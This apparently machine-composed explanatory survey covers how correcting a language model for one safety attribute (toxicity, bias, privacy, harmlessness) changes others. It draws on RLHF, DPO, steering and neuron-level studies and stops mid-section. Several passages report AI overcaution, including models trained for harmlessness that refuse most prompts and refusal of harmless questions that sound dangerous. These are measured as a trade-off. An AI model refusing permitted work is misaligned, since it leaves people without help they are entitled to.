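# Aligning a language model to several safety attributes at once: how they conflict, how rectification methods balance them, and whether joint treatment beats sequential fixes

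## Safety attributes and the single distribution they share

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and a chatbot uses one to write likely replies. Developers want those replies to be useful, free of abuse, even-handed between social groups, true, and careful with private data. Each of these is an attribute, a measurable property of the output. Training a model to do better on one attribute often changes its performance on another, and research on aligning a model to several attributes is largely about how to handle those changes.

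Interference is a change in one safety attribute caused by a correction aimed at another. One example involves Safe Unlearning, a training method meant to stop a model from producing harmful answers. Its developers published a corrected copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open chat model from Mistral AI. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong et al., 2025) compared the copy with the original. The rate of agreement with stereotyped sentences rose from 19% in the original to 49% in the copy. When the models were prompted for the email addresses of people in the Enron archive, a public collection of company mail, the share of correct addresses rose from 34% to 54%. However, the copy's judgments about which situations violate privacy were closer to human opinion. Both versions refused every direct request for private information, so a developer who checked only direct requests would have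 seen no change.

### How a model assigns probabilities

Given some text, the model returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, write the calculation as

$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{\exp(e(w)^{\top} f(c))}{\sum_{w'} \exp(e(w')^{\top} f(c))}$$

where $c$ is the text so far, $f(c)$ is a list of numbers that the network computes from it, and $e(w)$ is a similar list for each token in the vocabulary. The closer the match between the two lists, the likelier the token. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, which the training literature writes $\pi(y \mid x)$ and calls the policy.

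The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one, so lowering the probability of an insult raises the total probability of other continuations, and nothing in the formula ensures that those are fair or true. The same network computes $f(c)$ for every prompt, so an adjustment made on one kind of prompt can change the answers to others. Every attribute can be calculated from $\pi$. A model's toxicity, for example, is the average toxicity of its replies, weighted by their probabilities. Training a model to be less toxic changes $\pi$, so it can change the other attributes too.

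### Toxicity, bias and the rest

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a web service that scores comments. Its *How it Works* page describes a toxic text as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. To score a model, researchers commonly sample 25 short continuations of each prompt, keep the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and average those scores across prompts. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as its last day, after which nobody will be able to score new models with the tool that produced the older results.

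Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* that toxicity is a property of a single text, whereas bias is a difference between texts. "She worked as a nurse" is not biased by itself, but it becomes evidence of bias when the same model continues "He worked as a" with "doctor".

Liang and colleagues separate two forms. Take a context $c^{(1)}$ that mentions one group, and swap the group word to get $c^{(2)}$. The model has local bias if the next-token probabilities differ:

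$$p(w \mid c^{(1)}) \neq p(w \mid c^{(2)})$$

A language model has global bias if whole continuations $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$ differ in some measured property $g$, so that $|g(s^{(1)}) - g(s^{(2)})|$ is above zero. The property may be sentiment (how positive the wording is) or regard (how favorably the text describes the person). Correcting the bias must leave some associations intact. In "The man performing surgery is a", the link from "man" to "doctor" is the bias, but the link from "surgery" to "doctor" is ordinary knowledge.

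Toxicity can serve as the property $g$ used to measure bias, but neither toxicity nor bias implies the other. A model that insults men and women equally is toxic but shows no global bias on that measure, while a polite model that always makes the man the doctor is biased but not toxic. When Yang and colleagues debiased GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it described a Black person as a plantation manager. They count this output as offensive even though it reverses a stereotype.

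Tests of chat models often measure bias with questions instead. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine social categories. One item says that some parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who is a good preschool teacher. The right answer is "Not answerable". Half the questions are ambiguous in this way. The other half include enough facts to determine the answer, so that the test can detect models that always decline to judge. There is no formula for converting the resulting accuracy score into local or global bias.

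Helpfulness is how well a reply does what the user asked, usually as judged by human raters. Harmlessness means containing nothing that could hurt someone, so a flat refusal satisfies it. Truthfulness is agreement with the facts. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model cannot score well by saying nothing. Privacy means not revealing personal data that a model has picked up from its training text or the conversation.

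### Comparing distributions

Most correction methods need a way to express how far one distribution is from another. The standard choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $p$, of how much more likely the outcome is under $p$ than under $q$, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them can change its value. Suppose that after "he worked as a" a model gives "doctor" 0.9 and "nurse" 0.1, and after "she worked as a" it gives each 0.5. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.37, and the divergence of the second from the first is 0.51. Liang and colleagues measure local bias with KL and the Hellinger distance, which is the same in both directions.

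Mutual information answers a related question: how much does knowing the attribute value $a$ (here, the pronoun) reveal about the text $x$?

$$I(x; a) = \sum_a p(a)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid a) \,\|\, p(x)\big)$$

In the example, the two pronouns are equally common, so the average distribution is 0.7 for "doctor" and 0.3 for "nurse", and the mutual information is about 0.10. It would be zero if both pronouns led to the same distribution. Yang and colleagues minimise this quantity for both bias and toxicity.

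Perplexity is a check on the damage. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even guess among 20 tokens at each step. Researchers score the corrected model's output with a language model, often a larger one, and treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. This proxy is crude, since repetitive text also scores low, but large increases are still informative. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the debiasing method of Liang and colleagues raised GPT-2's perplexity from 11.4 to 18.4, and human fluency ratings fell from 4.18 to 1.95 out of 5.

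### Training on preferences

Chat models mostly acquire their attributes from comparisons. Annotators see two replies to a prompt and mark the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. A reward model is a network that turns such judgments into a score $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

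where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning the comparison.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the policy to earn high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

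$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how to solve this exactly. Folding the reward into the logarithm turns the whole objective into a single KL divergence between $\pi$ and another distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments coincide, so the best policy is that other distribution:

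$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ there to make the probabilities sum to one. Take two replies that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards one point apart. At $\beta = 1$ the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other; at $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times.

The formula also shows that improving one attribute can worsen another even when training works perfectly. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, but not in which direction. If replies that score high on $r$ tend to score low on a second attribute $g$, then raising their probability lowers the average of $g$. Refusals, for example, are harmless but unhelpful. For a light correction, the change in the average of $g$ is approximately the covariance of $r$ and $g$ among the reference model's replies to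 the prompt, divided by $\beta$.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, set out the steps. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model makes $Z(x)$ cancel, because both replies answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on pairs:

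$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply, relative to the reference model. In one pair from the gender training of Paraschou and colleagues, the preferred reply to the preschool question is "Not answerable" and the rejected reply is "The female teacher". The pair carries no information about age, disability or helpfulness, and the loss has no term for them.

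### Two objectives at once

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives the standard definition of "better" for two or more attributes, which is that one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the scores of all such policies make up the Pareto frontier. Training on one objective alone tends to produce an extreme result. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), the model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, so it had the highest harmlessness score in the comparison and the lowest helpfulness score.

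Suppose a question about medicines has three possible replies, with invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Careful answer | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A policy assigns a probability to each of the three replies. Choosing between the full answer and the refusal with equal probability averages 0.5 on each objective. Always giving the careful answer dominates that policy, and no other policy dominates it. The frontier consists of all mixes of the full and careful answers and all mixes of the careful answer and the refusal.

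Scalarisation combines the two objectives into a weighted sum, $w \cdot \text{helpfulness} + (1-w) \cdot \text{harmlessness}$. In this example, $w$ above about 0.73 selects the full answer, $w$ below about 0.22 selects the refusal, and anything between selects the careful answer. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may randomise, because the set of attainable scores is then convex. *Panacea* (2024) proves a similar result for RLHF and DPO.

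Varying the weights can reach the whole frontier, but a given weight does not always pick out a single point on it. Suppose a developer wants as much helpfulness as possible with harmlessness of at least 0.4. The best choice is an even mix of the full and careful replies, which scores 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness. At the only weight where this mix is optimal, every other mix of the two replies is equally good, so the weight cannot select the one the developer wants. A KL penalty breaks such ties, but someone still has to find the right weight. Wachi and colleagues warn against replacing a constraint with a fixed weight, which they call the "scalarization fallacy". *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that helpfulness and harmlessness have "no natural scalarization" and instead sets minimum levels for the secondary objectives.

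### Four approaches

Yang and colleagues argue for one joint procedure, in which the losses for all attributes are active at every step. Wachi and colleagues first align the model for helpfulness, then use the result as the starting point and reference model for safety. Because the reference model changes between stages in such sequences, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), who study them in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, score every stage against the original model. A third approach trains a separate model, or a separate set of weight changes, for each attribute and combines them afterwards. A fourth keeps the procedure mostly the same and changes the data. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) attributes the trade-off to training prompts that have a single intent, and builds prompts that combine several.

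They disagree on whether it matters that all the attributes are active at the same time. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with the KL penalty above and the right weight on safety, correcting for one attribute and then the other, in either order, gives exactly the same policy as correcting for both together. The proof assumes that each stage reaches its optimum. Real training, with limited data and one set of network weights for every attribute, stops short of that, so the disagreement is over how much is lost between the stages, and whether a joint procedure, a later combination or better prompts would prevent that loss.

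## Evidence that correcting one attribute changes others

### Detoxification and dialect

In 2021 two groups measured how making a language model less toxic affects harmless text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues) applied four methods to GPT-2. The first continued training the model on non-toxic comments. The second, PPLM (plug and play language models), adjusts the network's internal state as it generates text so that a toxicity classifier gives a lower score. The third, GeDi, combines the model's next-token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. The fourth and simplest draws ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

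All four methods reduced toxicity, but they hurt performance more on some kinds of text than on others. Under PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on non-toxic tweets that mention minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Some of the increase reflects a change of domain, because the training text was online comments and the test text was tweets, but that explains less well why the gap grew with the strength of the correction. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. At GeDi's strongest settings, it was almost 400 times as high. When crowdworkers compared GeDi with plain GPT-2, they chose GeDi as better at staying on topic only half as often for African-American English prompts as for white-aligned ones.

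Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels behind the toxicity classifier. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mark it as toxic. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such labels learns to give dialect and identity words high toxicity scores by themselves. Lowering a language model's toxicity score then makes it use those words less often.

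The formula for the optimal policy in the previous section roughly shows how fast this happens. If two phrasings were equally likely before training, but one scores 0.5 higher on toxicity because of its dialect, that phrasing becomes about 150 times less likely than the other when the reward is the negative of the toxicity score and $\beta = 0.1$. None of the four methods follows this formula exactly, but all depend on the same labels.

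Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar damage when they filtered the training data. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing every page whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the pages. They compared the models by loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had the lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss on that text the most. Filtering can therefore create a bias that was not there before. It also raised the loss more on tweets in African-American English, which the unfiltered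 model already handled worse, than on white-aligned tweets.

The same study gives reasons to distrust both of its automatic measures. When models had been strongly detoxified, human raters judged most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". That model also seemed to remain more toxic when prompted in African-American English. At least one of 25 continuations counted as toxic for 22% of those prompts, compared with 14% of white-aligned prompts, but human raters found no such difference.

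Loss can err in the other direction. Suppose a filter on the model's output lets every text through with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. A text's probability can then fall by a factor of at most $1/\epsilon$, and averaging over its $n$ tokens limits the rise in loss to

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

A filter that discards 99% of texts about female actors would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046. The strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic pages. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a heavily biased filter can also produce a small gap.

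### Conflicts and synergies in 32 models

Better labels might have fixed the dialect problem, but side effects also appear with training methods that use no toxicity classifier. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested models that had been trained on general human preferences. They measured toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy, and often found that an attribute had got worse after this training.

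Meng and colleagues ran the broadest test of targeted corrections, comparing 32 corrected models with their originals on nine risks, three each for safety, fairness and privacy. One of the safety risks is the refusal of harmless questions. They trained 18 of the corrected models by applying six methods to each of three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B). Other developers had published the remaining 14.

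For each risk, Meng and colleagues ran both models five times with matching prompts and random seeds, and calculated the relative change

$$\mathrm{RCR} = \frac{\text{risk after} - \text{risk before}}{\text{risk before}}$$

A conflict is a statistically significant rise ($p < 0.05$ in a paired t-test) in a risk that the correction did not target, and a synergy is a significant fall in such a risk. The counts exclude comparisons in which the risk started close to zero and barely moved, since a tiny change there can look like a doubling. Of the remaining 166 comparisons, 83 were conflicts, 45 synergies and 38 inconclusive, so 77.1% showed a significant change.

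Interference is clearly real, since chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 166. The percentage of significant results is a poor guide to its size, though, because a drop of 1.9% in one risk was enough to count as a synergy. The test also accounts for randomness in sampling replies but not for differences between training runs. The published models showed 41 conflicts and 8 synergies, while the models trained for the study showed 42 conflicts and 37 synergies. The finding that most side effects are harmful therefore comes mainly from the published models, which differ in age, size and training.

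In the 18 models trained for the study, the results depended heavily on which attribute the correction targeted:

| Target of the correction | Attribute affected | Conflicts | Synergies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |

Debiasing usually harmed privacy, whereas privacy corrections helped fairness about as often as they harmed it. Safety training mostly helped fairness, in some cases by a large margin. DPO on safety preferences cut the rate of agreement with stereotyped sentences from 75% to 29% in Llama-3.2-1B, from 42% to 33% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 39% to 32% in Gemma-2-2B. It also reduced the share of real email addresses that each model revealed, from 52% to 37% in Gemma's case. A developer who tried to prevent every side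 effect would lose these improvements.

Side effects depend on the method and the base model as much as on the attribute being corrected. Safe Unlearning more than doubled Mistral's agreement with stereotypes but reduced Llama-3.1-8B's from 42% to 17%. A side effect measured on one model may therefore be absent or reversed in another.

Results also depend on how demanding the test is. In Llama-3.2-1B, Safe Unlearning led to a 31% drop in how often the model failed to refuse direct requests for private information, but a 13% rise in email leakage. In the leakage test, the model is given an unfinished phrase such as "the email address of [name] is", sometimes after several genuine examples, and its completion is checked against the real address. A model can learn to refuse more often and still have the address in its weights, so a prompt that does not look like a request can elicit it.

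Perhaps any further training would have had these effects. To check, Meng and colleagues took four of the conflicts and trained the same base models on school mathematics problems instead, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps:

| Model and correction | Risk that rose | After the correction | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, privacy unlearning | Compliance with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
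| Llama-3.2-1B, bias unlearning | Poor judgment of privacy violations | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bias unlearning | Poor judgment of privacy violations | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, bias reduction by weight arithmetic | Compliance with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Unrelated training reproduced around a third of the increase in risk in two of the four cases and lowered the risk in the other two. General damage to the models doesn't explain the increases well either, because none of the 18 models lost more than 2.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The synergies had no controls with unrelated training, so some of them may be ordinary effects of further training.

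### From gender to other social attributes

Within fairness, correcting one bias can also change others, which researchers call bias spillover. Paraschou and colleagues trained three chat models with DPO on gender questions from BBQ, then tested them on all nine of its social categories. Averaged over all questions, accuracy rose in every category, by 14.5 percentage points in Mistral 7B, 7.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The changes are less uniform when the questions are split by whether they contain enough facts for an answer. The table shows these changes in percentage points. The gender row uses questions held back from training.

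| Category | Mistral, ambiguous | Mistral, facts given | Llama, ambiguous | Llama, facts given | Qwen, ambiguous | Qwen, facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +10.8 | +29.6 | +19.8 | +10.6 | +0.6 | +8.1 |
| Race/ethnicity | +6.6 | +25.5 | +11.6 | +3.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Nationality | +4.2 | +20.0 | +3.3 | +4.4 | +3.1 | +2.4 |
| Age | +1.9 | +23.6 | +6.4 | +9.7 | +8.4 | +3.3 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +23.5 | +2.4 | +17.2 | +2.8 | +7.3 |
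| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 | +26.4 | −0.8 | +8.2 | +1.2 | +6.6 |
| Disability | +2.2 | +26.7 | −4.0 | +9.1 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | +33.2 | −5.6 | +12.6 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | +25.1 | −14.3 | +20.3 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

Training on gender improved accuracy on race, nationality and age in all three models, whether or not the question had an answer. The clearest loss was on physical appearance. The models became more likely to name one of the two people in these questions, which improved accuracy when the facts supported a choice and lowered it when they did not. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the models picked the stereotyped person more often than the other, so the loss is evidence of more unfounded judgments but not necessarily of stronger prejudice.

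Part of the gain may come from learning the question format, which the training and test sets share. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed, and the percentages count only valid replies. Counting invalid replies as wrong would reduce its drop on physical appearance from 11.0 points to about 7.6. Qwen's published results on ambiguous questions include a p-value of 1.611, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the significance marks on its smaller changes are best ignored.

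Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found spillover with methods other than preference training. They targeted one kind of bias at a time in ten models of up to 7 billion parameters. Two of their four methods altered the network's internal state, one edited its weights, and one added an instruction to the prompt. They measured the effects with StereoSet, which tests whether a model gives higher probability to a stereotyped sentence or to one that contradicts the stereotype, and whether it prefers at least one of the two to an unrelated sentence. Targeted debiasing sometimes reduced the intended bias, but it frequently increased another bias or weakened the preference for sentences that make sense. The religion results are the least certain, because that category has only 78 items and sampling error alone is nearly 6 percentage points.

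### Shared directions and shared neurons

The two methods by which Chand and colleagues alter the internal state show in simple form how one correction can reach another attribute. At each layer the network represents a text as a list of numbers, $h$. To find a gender direction $v$, they feed in pairs such as "He is" and "She is", subtract one list from the other, and extract the main direction along which the differences vary. The correction then removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. With $v$ scaled to length one,

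$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose that the model represents a second attribute along some direction $u$. After the correction, the reading along $u$ is

$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h - (v \cdot h)(u \cdot v)$$

The other attribute stays the same for every text only if $u \cdot v = 0$, meaning the two directions are perpendicular. If they overlap, removing gender information also changes the other attribute, for better or worse depending on the signs. Real attributes may not lie along single directions, and later layers can mix perpendicular directions again, so the formula describes only the simplest way that correcting one attribute can change another.

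Keeping a correction small does not reliably prevent it from changing other attributes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five correction methods, known as steering methods, on three models. They discarded any setting that moved the next-token distribution on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Steering against hallucination still changed how often the models agreed with political opinions, by amounts ranging from 25% towards the right to 28% towards the left, depending on the model. A limit on the average change over ordinary prompts still allows large changes on a few kinds of prompt. Siu and colleagues summarise side effects as the root mean square of the changes across tests, which counts improvements as much as deteriorations. A high value therefore means that attributes are linked, whether or not steering did harm.

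Meng and colleagues looked for the link in individual neurons, the numbers that the network computes in its feed-forward layers. For each risk, they chose a word that indicates it, such as "Sure" for agreeing to a harmful request or "Yes" for endorsing a breach of privacy. They ranked neurons by their influence on that word's probability and kept the top 0.3% to 2.2%. They then selected the neurons that appeared on both the targeted risk's list and the affected risk's list, raised and lowered each one's value, and recorded the probabilities of both words. They call a neuron conflict-entangled if raising it lowers one risk and increases the other, and same-effect if raising it moves both risks in the same direction.

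They did this for seven cases and found between 30 and 185 conflict-entangled neurons in each, including the two synergies. In the four clear conflicts, training had shifted conflict-entangled neurons 1.14 to 2.19 times as much as same-effect ones, while in the synergies it had shifted the same-effect neurons more. Models thus contain both kinds of neuron, and the outcome seems to depend on which kind training shifts more.

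To test for cause and effect, Meng and colleagues restored the original values of these neurons in the corrected model while it processed a prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, bias unlearning had raised the average probability of "Yes" on privacy violations from 0.04 to 0.38, and restoring 165 neurons lowered it to 0.10. Across five conflicts, one of them weak, restoration reversed between 22% and 95% of the increase. Restoring the same number of other neurons from the same layers reversed at most 4%. In the two synergies, restoring the same-effect neurons reversed 28% and 38% of the improvement, although the first result was not significantly better than restoring other neurons. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of one word, which is only a proxy for behavior, and in some cases most of the change must have come from something other than the restored neurons.

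Conflict-Aware Freezing, a remedy based on this finding, freezes the weights of the conflict-entangled neurons at their original values. It trains all other weights with the unchanged correction method until the targeted risk meets the same standard as before. The risk scores below come from the full behavioral tests, and higher scores are worse.

| Model and correction | Risk affected | Original model | Ordinary correction | With freezing | Share of increase removed |
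|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, bias unlearning | Privacy judgment | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, privacy unlearning | Harmful compliance | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bias unlearning | Privacy judgment | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, privacy unlearning | Recognising stereotypes | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, bias unlearning | Privacy judgment | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |

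A value above 100% means that the risk ended up below its starting point. The 100% in the fourth row means less than the other values because the increase was only 0.009. Still, freezing at most 165 neurons helped in every case, and the models kept their MMLU scores. The conflicts are therefore partly avoidable, since the same method could meet its target with less harm elsewhere. However, the developer has to know beforehand which second risk to protect. Meng and colleagues report the frozen models' scores only on that risk, so freezing might have moved the harm to a third attribute undetected.

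### Correlations across models

All these interventions used models with at most 13 billion parameters. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) included much larger ones, but they compared finished models instead of changing them. They ran 46 tests on 121 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, all since superseded. They grouped the tests into nine areas and calculated how the scores vary together.

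The clearest trade-off is between resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, with a correlation of −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). The trade-off between safety on ordinary harmful prompts and answering those harmless questions is weaker, at −0.22, and its interval almost reaches zero. Other areas improve together; for example, models that hallucinate less also tend to write more secure code (0.73). Privacy is nearly unrelated to most other areas, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13, but its correlation with safety on ordinary harmful prompts is 0.38.

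A correlation across models does not show how correcting one attribute would change another in a single model. The models differ in size, training data and developer, and a developer that is careful about one attribute may also be careful about another. Even the correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in either score, so a model's resistance to jailbreaks is a poor predictor of how often it refuses harmless questions.

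Adjusting privacy may affect other attributes even when the correlation between them is near zero, because opposite effects can cancel out across a large collection of models. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, for example, DPO for safety reduced email leakage, while Safe Unlearning often increased it. Opposite effects can also cancel out within a single score. Deniz and colleagues average four privacy tests, including email extraction and judgments about privacy violations, and those two moved in opposite directions in the altered copy of Mistral.

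Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of the differences found between developers. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. However, almost everything about the training may have changed between the two models, and both the overall and privacy scores improved from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Comparing models built on the same base comes closer to an experiment. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with versions that had undergone distillation, which is training on the output of a stronger model. Versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost most of their ability to correctly classify sentences whose wording had been slightly changed to mislead them. In one case, the score fell from 56.9 to 2.6. A different distillation method lowered that score moderately in Llama and raised it in Qwen. Deniz and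 colleagues attribute the drop to overconfident predictions, but guessing should score at least 33 because each question has two or three possible answers. A score of 2.6 suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, perhaps because its reasoning ran past the limit of 2,048 tokens.

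## Three ways to write several constraints as one target distribution

Even perfect training can leave interference, so the choice of target, the distribution that training is supposed to reach, matters a lot. Developers can combine several constraints into one target as a mixture, a weighted geometric mean or a projection, and the three give different results.

Suppose a model produces four types of text: toxic or non-toxic, and in each case female-coded or male-coded, depending on the gender of the people in the text. In this invented example, 30% of the model's output is toxic and 40% is female-coded at the start. The developer wants 5% toxic and 50% female-coded.

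| Type of text | Original | Detoxified only | Balanced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, female-coded | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.250 |
| Toxic, male-coded | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| Non-toxic, female-coded | 0.200 | 0.271 | 0.250 |
| Non-toxic, male-coded | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.417 |
| **All toxic** | 30% | 5% | 33.3% |
| **All female-coded** | 40% | 30.5% | 50% |

Detoxifying divides both toxic entries by six and scales up the other two so that the total is still one. Two thirds of the toxic texts are female-coded, so this cuts the female-coded share to 30.5%. Balancing scales up both female-coded entries, and because half of the female-coded texts are toxic, toxicity rises to 33.3%. Each correction meets its own target exactly but moves the other attribute further from its target.

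### Mixtures

A mixture is a weighted average of distributions $p_1, \dots, p_k$, with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one:

$$m(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(x)$$

To sample from it, pick a component at random according to the weights and let that component write the text. The mixture is also the answer to an optimisation problem. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states the classical identity

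$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, q)$$

which follows from splitting $\log(p_i/q)$ into $\log(p_i/m) + \log(m/q)$ and averaging. The first term on the right does not contain $q$. The second is zero when $q = m$ and positive otherwise, so the mixture is the distribution with the smallest weighted divergence from its components.

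The share of toxic text in a mixture is the weighted average of the shares in its components. An even mixture of the detoxified and balanced models is therefore 19.2% toxic and 40.2% female-coded, so the gender balance barely changes. No choice of weights can make the mixture less toxic than its least toxic component. If a component with a weight of one half leaks an email address in 2% of its texts, at least 1% of the mixture's texts will contain a leak, even if the other components never leak.

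Mixtures suit debiasing better, because the components are versions of the same model for different groups rather than faulty models. Averaging the distributions that follow "he" and "she" gives one distribution for both. Yang and colleagues interpret their mutual-information objective as learning such a mixture, with equal weights for the groups and a weight close to zero for toxic text.

### Geometric means and tilting

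Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence changes the answer. The problem is now to find the $q$ that minimises $\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_i)$, with weights that again sum to one. Writing out the sum gives

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_i) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, g) - \log Z$$

where

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

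is the weighted geometric mean and $Z$ makes it sum to one. Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$, the best choice is $q = g$. (The literature disagrees on names: Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, call this direction of the divergence "reverse", while *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it "forward".)

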